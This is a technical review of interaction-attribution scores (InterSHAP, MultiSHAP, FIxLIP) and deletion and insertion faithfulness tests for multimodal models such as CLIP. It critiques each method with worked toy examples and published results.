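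The network's score on the combination-only dataset fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues offer two explanations. Their XOR rule for several modalities gives a positive label when exactly one digit is 1, so two 1s are enough to determine the label, which leaves less synergy in the data. The networks also learned the task less well, with F1 (a measure of accuracy) falling from 94.4 to 76.4. The researchers also can't rule out that the score itself contributed to the drop.

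InterSHAP scores for different numbers of modalities are not on the same scale. In the three-input AND, the interaction entries sum to 1.5, and each modality's own effect is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Taking absolute values, interactions make up 1.5 out of 2, or 75%. For a four-input AND, the share is 67%. Both models consist entirely of interaction and should score 100%. Their rule isn't an AND, so this calculation doesn't account for the exact figures.

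Even with two modalities, a decomposition can have the right sum and still be wrong. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies the score to models that predict brain tumour survival from tissue slides and RNA. In its worked example, the joint output is 1.05, the slides alone give 0.4 and the RNA alone gives 0.6. It reports 0.425 for the slides, 0.6 for the RNA and 0.025 for the interaction, and notes that these sum to 1.05, as efficiency requires. But 0.425 is the slides' Shapley value, which already contains half the interaction, while 0.6 is the RNA's output alone. Using each modality's output alone gives 0.4 for the slides, 0.6 for the RNA and 0.05 for the interaction. The interaction share is then 4.8% rather than 2.4%, though the model is close to additive either way.

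The same study measures interactions on the logarithm of the risk, because the risk itself is an exponential and would make an additive model appear to have interactions.

### MultiSHAP: scoring pairs of patches and words

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) scores every pair of one image patch and one word, so it can show which part of the picture interacts with which word, which an InterSHAP score can't. The method draws a random set of patches and words to keep, blacks out the other patches and replaces the other words with a mask token. For a patch and a word that are both missing, it then measures Δ, which is the model's output with both restored, minus the output with only the patch restored, minus the output with only the word restored, plus the output with neither. It averages Δ over up to 128 random sets. The scores form a table with one row per patch and one column per word, and each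 column can be shown as a heatmap.

Wang and Wang define the target as the Shapley interaction index, but their algorithm draws sets uniformly from all possible sets. Each set therefore gets equal weight, which yields the Banzhaf index with p = 0.5. The two indices differ in practice. With 49 patches and 10 words, a uniform draw nearly always keeps between a third and two thirds of the input, so the scores measure interactions when about half of the picture and question is masked. They also mention sampling by size, which would yield the Shapley index if each size were equally likely.

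Wang and Wang summarize each table by its synergy ratio, the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of all scores. In their examples, this ratio does not indicate whether the answer is right. A model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" with a ratio of 0.41, and wrongly called a white bottle top orange with a ratio of 0.62. They describe the first as helpful suppression of misleading evidence from the white dog, and the second as false synergy with colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator. These accounts are plausible, but they depend on which output the scores explain. The method section describes it first as the score for the predicted answer and then as the score for the correct one. For the bottle top, the predicted answer is "orange" and the correct one is "white". If the scores explain "white", a positive interaction was evidence against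 the mistake.

The table also leaves out single effects and interactions within a modality, so its entries don't sum to the joint gain or to any other stated total.

A negative entry is ambiguous in another way. Suppose a caption cancels what a picture shows, so that the image alone raises the output by 1, the text alone does nothing, and together they also do nothing. The dividend is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for OR, although the inputs here conflict and in OR they back each other up. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* raises this problem and adds a second score for redundancy. Let g be the gain from the better of the two inputs alone, and g_both the gain from both. Leaving aside the averaging over backgrounds, the score is

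max(0, min(g_both, g)) / (1 + |g_both − g|).

This gives 1 for OR, 0 for AND and 0 for the conflicting caption, as it should. But it also gives 1 for the Text-only model, where the text alone provides the full gain and the image provides none. The paper describes redundancy as a case where either feature nearly suffices, but the formula uses only the better one's gain. Using the weaker input's gain in the numerator would give Text-only a score of 0.

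### FIxLIP: fitting CLIP's score over random masks

The interaction scores that Baniecki, Muschalik and their co-authors developed for CLIP come from a method they call FIxLIP. It approximates v(M), the image-caption similarity when only the patches and words in M are kept, by

v̂(M) = e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij,

where the first sum covers the inputs in M and the second covers the pairs in M. The pairs can be two patches, two words or one of each. Baniecki and colleagues judge such a fit by its p-faithfulness:

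F_p = Σ_M p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|) · (v(M) − v̂(M))².

This is the average squared error when a random mask keeps each patch or word with probability p. Despite the name, lower is better. FIxLIP uses the scores that minimize this error, so its pair scores are weighted Banzhaf interactions.

The method draws separate random masks for the image and the caption, and CLIP encodes each masked image and each masked caption once. The similarity depends only on the two resulting vectors, so comparing every masked image with every masked caption takes almost no extra computation. With 1,000 masks of each kind, 2,000 encodings give a million values of v, which a least-squares fit turns into scores. Baniecki and colleagues report that this makes running the model over 20 times faster than sampling whole masks, and the complete procedure about 5 times faster. The approach works because Banzhaf weights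 allow each modality to be masked independently. They say it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be separated in the same way.

A user can convert FIxLIP scores into one score per input by adding to e_i a fraction p of every pair score that includes i. For AND, whose only nonzero score is a pair score of 1, each input gets p. These are the weights of the best additive fit. The user can therefore draw an ordinary heatmap from FIxLIP scores, but can't recover the pair scores from the heatmap.

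With only two inputs, the fit has four coefficients to match four values of v, so the error is zero and the total is exact. With more inputs, a fit can have a low error over many masks while its scores sum to the wrong total. For the video model at p = 0.9, the best fit has a constant of 0.729, single scores of −0.81 and pair scores of 0.9. Its average squared error is only 0.0007, and it predicts 0.999 for the full input, where the true value is 1. But the scores without the constant sum to 0.27, although the joint gain is 1. The fit predicts 0.729 for the empty input, where v is 0, but this error hardly affects p-faithfulness because only one random mask in a thousand is empty.

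A fit with p = 0.9 is therefore useful for predicting CLIP's output when a few patches are covered, but its scores can't be read as shares of the whole similarity score.

### A pointing test with several objects

Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether explanations connect words to the right parts of an image. They joined four ImageNet photographs into one image and gave CLIP a text naming between one and four of the objects. For each word, a score counts as correct if it is positive on a patch that shows the named object or negative on any other patch. The final measure is the share of the total absolute score that is correct, averaged over 500 inputs, and a random explanation gets 0.25.

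| Explanation | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| GAME (one score per input) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP (one score per input) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, three values of p | 0.78–0.83 | 0.81–0.85 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP (patch-word pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.92 |

With four objects, methods that give one score per input fall almost to chance, because a single heatmap that highlights all four objects is right about only a quarter of the image for any one word. The test confirms that pair scores can express something that single scores can't. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since it assumes that CLIP links each word to the matching photograph. If CLIP confuses two of the objects, an accurate explanation scores lower. SigLIP-2, a newer encoder of the same size, scored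 0.89 with four objects, against 0.85 for CLIP under the same explainer. SigLIP-2 may be easier to explain, or it may simply match words to objects better.

An explanation can link words to objects very well and still fail to account for the model's output. XCLIP does best on the four-object test, but it doesn't estimate single effects or interactions within a modality, so its scores need not sum to the joint gain. Baniecki and colleagues think these omissions also explain why it does poorly when they delete and insert inputs in order of rank.

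In one of their examples, an image had a caption that mentioned a doll, and the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar". The pair score shows that CLIP connected the two, whereas a heatmap might highlight both without showing the connection.

### How a baseline creates or erases an interaction

A dividend compares four values of v, and three of them involve the baseline. Take a model that outputs the XOR of an image digit and a text digit, and suppose the image digit is 1 and the text digit is 0. The output is 1. If the baseline is 0 for both digits, masking the text changes nothing, because it was already 0. The values are then v(none) = 0, v(image) = 1, v(text) = 0 and v(both) = 1, and the dividend is

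1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

The textbook example of interaction has none, and the explanation gives the image all the credit. If one instead averages over both possible values of a missing digit, each equally likely, the output is 0.5 whenever either digit is missing. The dividend becomes

1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5,

and neither digit has an effect alone. The interaction now accounts for the whole joint gain, which is itself 0.5 instead of 1.

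| Image digit, text digit | Output | Dividend, zero baseline | Dividend, average over fair bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

With the zero baseline, three of the four inputs show no interaction and the fourth shows a very large negative one. These values are correct, because the zero baseline measures the effect of changing each digit from 0 to its present value, and at (1, 0) only the image digit changes. MultiSHAP's black patches are a baseline of this kind, so a patch already black in the photograph can't interact with any word.

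A baseline can also create an interaction in a model that has none. For the text-only model trained on redundant data, filling in a missing text digit from the image gives v(none) = 0.5 and v(image) = v(text) = v(both) = 1. The pair's dividend is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, even though the model never uses the image. Drawing the missing digit at random gives a dividend of zero. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the choice between these two methods matters in the same way for the Shapley-Taylor index.

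Some studies test more than one baseline. The study of brain tumours replaces a missing modality with its average embedding and reports that its results held up with shuffled or zero embeddings. Agreement across baselines makes an interaction more credible, though all three could share a weakness.

### Cost, and interactions among three or more inputs

For whole modalities, computation is rarely a problem. The number of model runs InterSHAP needs doubles with each added modality, but four modalities need only 16 runs per example. Wenderoth and colleagues note that models normally take fewer than ten modalities.

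The number of scores grows quickly when the inputs are patches and words. A CLIP input of 226 patches and words has 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million values of v per explanation, whereas a gradient heatmap takes roughly a second to compute. To save work, they can keep only the 72 inputs with the largest single scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or score only the 5,880 pairs of a patch and a word. The first shortcut may miss inputs whose positive and negative effects cancel, which are among those where pair scores are most needed. On a laptop, with images of just 49 patches, MultiSHAP took 17.5 seconds per example using 32 random sets and 70 seconds using 128.

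None of these methods goes beyond pairs. The same CLIP input has about 1.9 million groups of three, and Baniecki and colleagues leave higher orders to future work. This could matter, since judging whether the red cup is to the left of the plate seems to need at least two regions of the picture and several words at once. As the three-input AND showed, when an explanation stops at pairs, such an effect appears in the pair scores, and in some indices as negative single scores, where a reader can't distinguish it from effects that involve only one or two inputs.

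### Interaction shares as evidence of synergy

Several papers from 2026 use InterSHAP to judge training methods meant to make models combine their modalities better. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties to training, one for depending heavily on any single modality and one for failing to beat the average of the single-modality predictions. *InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to stay consistent when random parts of each modality's features are missing. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a training objective for synergy. All three report higher InterSHAP scores.

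| Method | Dataset | InterSHAP without it | InterSHAP with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCR | CREMA-D, emotions in video | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| MSCR | AVE, events in video | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| MSCR | UCF101, actions in video | 12.1% | 18.2% |
| InfMasking | UR-FUNNY, humour | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| InfMasking | MIMIC, hospital records | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| InfMasking | MUTE, hateful content | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| InfMasking | MAMI, hateful content | 3.8% | 6.7% |
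| Interactions bottleneck | UR-FUNNY, humour | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Interactions bottleneck | MIMIC, hospital records | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The bottleneck paper calls its figures "strong empirical evidence" of richer complementary interactions. The consistent rise is probably real, because InfMasking's gains come from eight runs per setting, with p-values between 0.003 and 0.035. But a larger share of interaction does not necessarily mean more synergy. The score does not account for signs, so a model that became more like OR would also score higher. The score is also a ratio, so if the interaction stays at 0.05 while the single effects shrink from 0.95 to 0.45, it doubles from 5% to 10%. This is a particular concern for MSCR, because one of its penalties directly discourages dependence on single modalities.

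MSCR's second test uses the labels to measure how often the full model is right on examples where every single-modality predictor is wrong. With one type of encoder, this rate rose from 5.9% to 10.0% on CREMA-D and from 6.9% to 13.0% on AVE. This is better evidence that the model combines modalities usefully, but with more than two classes, getting these examples right doesn't require interaction either. If the correct label is fear, the picture predictor might give anger 0.50 and fear 0.45, while the sound predictor gives joy 0.50 and fear 0.45. Both are wrong, but averaging their outputs gives the right answer.

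Wen and colleagues interpret their scores more cautiously, stating that InterSHAP measures attribution within a trained predictor rather than synergistic information about the label. They estimate that information separately, using the decomposition that Liang and colleagues applied to multimodal data. The estimates rose by 18% to 30% on four datasets. Those estimators missed at least half of the synergy in earlier tests on synthetic data, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

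A higher interaction share can come from more synergy, more redundancy or weaker single effects. Reporting the signed average interaction and the single effects, both in the units of the output, would show which of these caused it. InterSHAP computes these numbers before it takes absolute values.

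## Deletion and insertion tests with several modalities

If an explanation ranks one image patch first and another last, removing the first should change the model's output more than removing the last. Deletion and insertion tests check this by running the model on partly masked inputs. Researchers designed these tests for image classifiers, so anyone who applies them to an image and a text has to decide what happens to one modality while the other changes.

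### The standard procedure

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the tests in their usual form to evaluate heatmaps for image classifiers. They wanted a test that needed no human judges. A common alternative was to check whether a heatmap fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. But if a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road under it, a heatmap that correctly marks the road scores worse on this check.

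The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with its baseline, run the model and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Continue down the ranking until every feature has been replaced.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of features removed, and take the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a small area under the curve is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

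Let N be the set of n features under test and T_k the k features with the highest scores. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, write the areas as sums of trapezoids. With one feature per step, their formulas become

Deletion = Σ [ v(N without T_{k−1}) + v(N without T_k) ] / 2n

Insertion = Σ [ v(T_{k−1}) + v(T_k) ] / 2n,

where k runs from 1 to n. Some researchers combine the two into one number, insertion minus deletion, which is the area between the curves.

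Suppose a model answers a question about a picture divided into four patches, and we remove patches but keep the question. The probability of its answer is 0.9 with all four patches and 0.1 with none.

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output during deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Output during insertion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The deletion area is 0.35 and the insertion area is 0.625, a difference of 0.275. Reversing the ranking swaps the two areas and makes the difference −0.275, because removing the lowest-ranked patches first leaves the same sets of patches that insertion builds up under the original ranking. Since every ranking has a reverse with the opposite difference, the average difference over random rankings is zero.

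This symmetry requires both tests to use the same baseline, but Petsiuk and colleagues use different ones. They delete pixels by setting them to a constant value, but start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, because adding clear pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp edges that can mislead a classifier, which may mistake an oval region for a balloon. Blurring works badly for deletion, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. With two baselines, a random ranking need not average zero. Words have no obvious blurred version, so a multimodal test also needs a separate baseline for text. For CLIP, Baniecki and colleagues set masked patches to zero and hide masked words from the text encoder's attention, but keep the caption's start and end markers.

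The areas under the deletion and insertion curves depend only on the order of the scores, so these tests can't show whether attributions should sum to the joint predictive power of the modalities. Chen and colleagues also report the correlation between the scores of the removed features and the fall in output. This measure uses the size of the scores, but rescaling them all doesn't change it either.

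### What happens to the other modality

In the example above, the question stayed in place while the patches changed. One could also remove the question before testing the patches. A joint test changes both modalities, either by removing the same proportion of each at every step or by putting patches and words into one ranking. These procedures start and end at different values of v, so the output can fall by different amounts. The last four columns show the total fall for each toy model.

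| Procedure | Start | End | Additive | AND | OR | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, text intact | v(both) | v(text) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the image, text absent | v(image) | v(none) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both in equal proportions | v(both) | v(none) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both in one ranking | v(both) | v(none) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A test usually has little to measure when the score is the same at both endpoints. The first row minus the second equals the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, which is the interaction between the modalities. Measuring it therefore requires testing the image both with and without the text, but no further tests.

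Only the joint tests cover the whole change from v(none) to v(both), the total that Shapley values divide. They also take the model further from ordinary inputs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on explaining image classifiers, prefers deletion to insertion partly because deletion starts at the real image, while insertion starts at an arbitrary black one. By the same reasoning, removing patches with the question intact keeps inputs closer to ordinary ones than removing them after deleting the question. The second procedure measures what a picture contributes to an answer when there is no question, and many vision-language models will have had no such inputs in training.

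Removing equal proportions of each modality requires a ranking only within each modality. With 196 patches and 12 words, the test removes about 16 patches with each word. But it ignores how the explanation divides credit between image and text. For the Text-only model, two explanations that rank the words identically get the same area, even if one gives the image no credit and the other gives it 90%.

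### One ranking for patches and words

A single ranking does test the division of credit, but only if patch scores and word scores are in the same units. Suppose the Text-only model's answer depends entirely on the word "banana", in a question of 12 words with a picture of 196 patches. If an explanation ranks "banana" first, the output falls from 1 to 0 at the first of 208 removals, and the deletion area is about 0.002. Now suppose a different method produced the patch scores, and they all happen to be larger than the word scores. All 196 patches are then removed first, the output stays at 1 until the 197th removal, and the area is 0.94. The ranking of the words is the same in both cases, and a test on the words alone would give 0.04 each time.

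If one method produced all the scores and ranked every patch above "banana", the bad result is a fair mark against it. If the scores came from two methods, the explanation doesn't imply that ranking, and the area under the curve mostly reflects a choice of units. Integrated Gradients, for instance, gives scores in units of the output, but attention weights have no such units.

Even when scores are in the same units, the area under the deletion curve can depend on how finely the image is divided. Suppose the image and the text each contribute 0.5 to the output, spread evenly over 196 patches and 12 words. Each word then scores 0.042 and each patch 0.0026, so the test deletes the words first. This order is correct, because removing a word lowers the output more than removing a patch. The area is 0.28. With the same image divided into 49 patches, the test still deletes the words first, but they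 now make up 20% of the features instead of 6%, and the area rises to 0.35. The model is the same and the explanation is equally accurate, so areas from a joint test are comparable only when the inputs are divided into features in the same way.

Shapley values avoid the problem of units if one computes them from a single v that covers patches and words together. Banzhaf values computed from the same v are also in the same units, even though they generally don't sum to the joint gain. A joint ranking therefore needs a common value function but not the efficiency axiom.

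### Testing one modality at a time in practice

Published tests often change one modality at a time. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews research from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, most of them multimodal. It describes two studies, by Chefer and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that masked between 10% and 90% of each modality separately and measured the model's accuracy. Both studies also removed the least important features first, which should leave accuracy stable. If both tests use the same baseline, this produces the same inputs as the insertion test, in reverse order.

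Kibria and colleagues call the evaluation of multimodal explanations largely unsystematic. They count 47 papers that judged explanations qualitatively and 18 that used some objective measure of faithfulness; some did both. They say that a multimodal test of robustness, or how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input, has to alter one modality, every pair, or all of them. The same list would suit deletion tests, so a video with pictures, sound and subtitles would need seven tests, three for single modalities, three for pairs and one for all three together.

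The recent paper *Less is More* tests multimodal models by changing only the image. Chen and colleagues explain how CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind, which all match images to text, classify ImageNet photographs, using 5,000 that each model recognized correctly. The text encoder turns the class name into a vector, which stays fixed while the test removes regions of the photograph. On CLIP, their method LiMA had an area under the curve of 0.09 for deletion and 0.74 for insertion, compared with 0.14 and 0.48 for the gradient method Grad-ECLIP.

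Holding the text fixed is reasonable when the text is just "chameleon". For a caption or a question, the same test would show which regions matter given the full text, but not which words the model used or whether a shorter text would have been enough.

The size of LiMA's lead also calls for some caution. LiMA chooses regions one at a time, searching for the set with the best value of an objective. Apart from a constant, two of the objective's four terms add up to the image's match with the text when only the chosen regions remain, minus its match when only the other regions remain. This difference is the gap between the insertion and deletion curves at that step, measured on the match score. The result therefore shows that the search works, but it is weaker evidence that LiMA's explanations are more faithful in other respects.

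Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) tested both modalities, one after the other, in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*. They predicted whether patients would die in intensive care from clinical notes and measurements such as heart rate over the first 48 hours. They explained the measurements with Integrated Gradients and the notes with methods based on attention, so they couldn't rank the two sets of scores together. They then masked the 5, 10 or 15 highest-ranked words or word fragments, or the same number of time points, and compared the result with random masking. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

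| Number masked | Text, top-ranked | Text, random | Time points, top-ranked | Time points, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.664 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
| 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 | 0.585 | 0.632 |

Ravichandran and colleagues conclude from the larger drops that the measurements play the more important role. The random columns suggest another reason for the difference, which is that a time point holds more of the input than a piece of a word does. Masking five random time points lowered performance by 0.104, while masking five random pieces of text did not lower it. The text results also appear to come from a model that reads only text, and the other results from the combined model.

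Comparing each ranking with random masking is a fairer way to judge the explanations. With 5 features masked, the time-point ranking beats random masking by 0.062 and the text ranking beats it by 0.032. With 15 masked, the text ranking has the larger margin, 0.065 against 0.047. The experiment therefore supports both rankings but doesn't show which modality mattered more.

### Agarwal's keep and remove tests

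Agarwal writes his keep and remove tests as two inequalities for each modality m. Let x be the full input and f the model's output. Let x_keep be the input in which modality m retains only the parts that the explanation highlights, and x_remove the input in which modality m loses exactly those parts. An explanation has to satisfy

|f(x) − f(x_keep)| ≤ ε_keep

|f(x) − f(x_remove)| ≥ ε_remove,

where ε_keep and ε_remove are thresholds that may differ between modalities. An explanation has to pass both tests for every modality.

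Both altered inputs leave every other modality intact. The formal test therefore never removes parts of two modalities together, although Agarwal aims to capture the modalities' joint predictive power.

The toy models show what this leaves out. Treat each modality as one part, and let a correct explanation highlight both inputs for Additive, AND and OR, but only the text for Text-only. Set ε_keep to 0.1 and ε_remove to 0.3. All four explanations pass the keep test for both modalities. The remove test gives these changes in the output:

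| Model | Remove highlighted image parts | Remove highlighted text parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |
| AND | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| OR | 0 | 0 | Fails for both |
| Text-only | 0 | 1 | Fails for the image |

No other explanation would do better on the last two models, because removing either input from the OR model leaves its output unchanged, and so does removing the image from the Text-only model.

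Setting ε_remove to zero for a modality that the model ignores would let every explanation pass for that modality, and choosing that threshold requires knowing in advance what the explanation was supposed to reveal. The failure also conflicts with Agarwal's other requirement, Granger modality influence, under which a reliable explainer has to signal when a model ignores the image. An explainer that does so by highlighting nothing in the image fails his remove test.

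The keep test also has a gap. Suppose an explanation of the OR model highlights nothing. Keeping only the highlighted parts of the image then masks the whole image, but the text remains and the output stays at 1. Masking the whole text instead also leaves the output at 1, so the empty explanation passes both keep tests. It fails both remove tests, as the correct explanation does, so Agarwal's conditions give the same four results for both explanations.

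Two joint tests would separate the correct explanation from the empty one. Keeping only the highlighted parts of both modalities leaves the output at 1 for the correct explanation and lowers it to 0 for the empty one. Removing the highlighted parts of both lowers the output to 0 for the correct explanation and leaves it at 1 for the empty one. The correct explanation of Text-only also passes both tests, but so would one that wrongly highlights the image along with the text, so the joint tests can't replace the tests on single modalities.

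### Deletion and insertion for pair scores

Pair scores don't give a ranking of single features. If a patch and a word have a high score only as a pair, neither has an obvious place in the order. Baniecki and colleagues solve this for FIxLIP, which fits single and pair scores to CLIP's output on masked inputs, by choosing sets of features directly. For each size k, the test has three steps:

1. Add up the single and pair scores inside each possible set of k patches and words to get the predicted output v̂.
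2. Find the set with the highest prediction, M_max,k, and the set with the lowest, M_min,k.
3. Run CLIP on both sets to get the true outputs.

The true outputs for the highest sets form the insertion curve. Those for the lowest sets, read from the largest set to the smallest, form the deletion curve. The final score is

Σ [ v(M_max,k) − v(M_min,k) ], summed over all sizes k.

If all pair scores are zero, the highest-scoring set contains the k features with the highest single scores, and the lowest-scoring set contains the k with the lowest. The method is then the same as the ordinary deletion and insertion tests, so it can evaluate explanations with and without pair scores on the same scale.

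With pair scores, the best set of a given size may not contain the best set one size smaller. Suppose input a raises the output by 0.5 regardless of the other inputs, while inputs b and c, such as a word and the patch it describes, have no effect separately but raise the output by 0.8 together. The best set of size one is {a}, with an output of 0.5, but the best set of size two is {b, c}, with an output of 0.8.

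An explanation with these scores gets 0.5 − 0 for size one and 0.8 − 0.5 for size two, a total of 0.8. A single ranking has to build each set by adding to the previous one. If it starts with a, its set of size two is {a, b} or {a, c}, which gives an output of only 0.5, while the two lowest-ranked inputs, b and c, give 0.8. It therefore gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for size two and a total of 0.2, and no other order does better. The gain from pair scores is real, because the explanation has identified a combination of sets that no single ranking can produce. But the curves no longer show what happens as more of the same input is removed, since a patch can disappear at one step and return at the next.

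Finding the best sets exactly is infeasible for dozens of patches and words, so Baniecki and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from different single features and repeatedly adds the one that improves the prediction most. A poor curve can therefore come from a poor explanation or from a search that missed the best set.

They ran the test on CLIP with 1,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO and averaged the curves, scaled so that the full input is 100% and the fully masked input is 0%. FIxLIP separated the two curves better than the gradient and attention methods that give one score per input. It found features whose removal sharply lowered the similarity score, and others whose removal raised it. During fitting, a mask keeps each feature with probability p. As expected, FIxLIP did better with p = 0.7 when less than half of the input was missing, and with p = 0.3 when more than half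 was missing.

XCLIP did poorly, and Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it scores only pairs of one patch and one word. A set of patches alone has no such pairs, so XCLIP predicts the same value for all patch-only sets and doesn't indicate which patches to keep.

Some of the lowest-scoring sets remove evidence and also leave words that conflict with the picture. In one example, FIxLIP kept caption words about a man and a smiling child but masked their faces in the picture. CLIP's similarity score fell below its value for the fully masked input. A method with one score per input kept the word "restaurant", and the similarity stayed near the masked level. FIxLIP's set scored better on the test, presumably because its words no longer matched the visible picture. A deletion curve below zero is therefore evidence that the explanation can predict a mismatch. It doesn't measure how much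 evidence the missing patches supplied. This can't happen in the same way with a single modality, because there is no second input to contradict what is left.

The comparison somewhat favours FIxLIP, because FIxLIP fits its scores to masked inputs of the kind the test uses, while the gradient methods use no masked inputs. The 1,000 pairs also had the highest CLIP similarity scores, so the results describe close matches between image and caption. Results could differ for captions that fit badly, where an explanation might be most useful. Baniecki and colleagues also report that FIxLIP keeps its advantage on a CLIP model with smaller patches, but that the explanations become less faithful as the number of patches grows.

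The curves cover only two sets of each size, both chosen using the explanation. Baniecki and colleagues therefore also test 1,000 random masks for each input and compute the rank correlation between the predicted outputs and CLIP's real ones. Earlier methods reached only about 0.5. FIxLIP did better, most clearly when the random masks kept features at the same rate as the masks used to fit it.

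## Where deletion and insertion tests fail

A flat deletion curve can mean that the explanation highlights the wrong patches or that the model's prediction doesn't depend on the picture. A steep curve can mean that the explanation highlights the right patches or that the model's output degrades wherever the picture is damaged. Researchers have to rule out the second possibility in each case before using the curve to judge the explanation.

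### When either input is enough

Suppose we test an explanation of the chart in the OR model and leave in place the written table, which is also enough to answer the question. The output stays at 1 even after we remove every patch of the chart. The deletion area is therefore 1, the worst possible score, and the insertion area is also 1, the best possible score. Ky and colleagues use this limiting case to argue that the tests can't distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one, since both get the same two scores.

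The curve accurately shows that the chart makes no difference while the table is present, but it is not evidence about the explanation. The Text-only model produces the same curves, and an explanation of that model that highlights the chart would be wrong. Only a second test of the chart, with the table removed, distinguishes the two models.

Partial redundancy weakens the test but doesn't make it useless. If the output stays between v(text) and v(both) throughout, the insertion and deletion scores can differ by at most v(both) − v(text). For a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.85 from the text and 0.90 with the picture added, insertion minus deletion is between −0.05 and 0.05 for every explanation. Small side effects of the masking could easily be that large.

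Ky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They treat a human-drawn box around the racket as a perfect explanation, but its deletion curve stays nearly flat. This is weaker evidence than the OR model, because the model they tested may have answered from the tennis court or from the question, in which case the box's poor score is correct.

Redundant items can be common. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* compares the answers ten vision-language models give when they have both inputs with the answers they give when they have only one. Either input alone reproduced the joint answer on 80.9% of items in an IsoBench task about whether a mathematical function is odd or even, and on 54.6% of items in a task about the maximum flow through a network. For those items, removing the whole picture leaves the answer the same, although its probability may change.

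### Do image tests and text tests agree?

Ky and colleagues also looked for signs of failure in three vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5. They used yes/no questions from RePOPE about whether an object is in an image, and multiple-choice questions from CVBench and MMStar. They compared nine explainers, including one that assigns random scores. Each explainer got an image score, which is insertion minus deletion on the image with the question intact, and a text score, which is the same measure on the question with the image intact.

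Ky and colleagues then compared the two rankings of explainers using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Overall, τ was −0.06 (p = 0.92), so the rankings agreed no better than chance. It was 0.22 on RePOPE (p = 0.48) and 0.50 on MMStar (p = 0.08). They call this an "evaluation collapse", attribute it to redundancy between the modalities, and propose scoring synergy instead.

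Nine explainers form 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.22 means that the two tests order 22 of them the same way, and a τ of 0.50 means 27. Averaging the published scores over the three models reproduces both τ values and gives 0.39 for CVBench. The tests therefore agree on more pairs than they disagree on for every dataset, although nine explainers are too few to rule out chance. Averaging over the datasets as well gives 0.44. The overall figure of −0.06 must come from some other way of pooling the results, and the evidence that the tests contradict each other is weaker than that figure implies.

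An explainer can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, so even a clear disagreement would not prove the tests invalid. With InternVL on MMStar, Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, had the highest image score (0.212) but a text score of only 0.046. AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the network, scored only 0.068 for images but 0.308 for text. AttnLRP's low image score may have a cause unrelated to redundancy. Ky and colleagues left out a rule that its developers recommend for image layers, because the rule caused numerical errors, and they think the omission probably affected its heatmaps.

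The image scores also differ greatly between models. The table gives the lowest and highest average image score among the nine explainers.

| Model | RePOPE | CVBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.003 to 0.007 | −0.001 to 0.008 | −0.005 to 0.005 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −0.133 to 0.141 | −0.026 to 0.069 | −0.051 to 0.150 |
| InternVL-3.5 | −0.062 to 0.211 | −0.054 to 0.171 | −0.038 to 0.212 |

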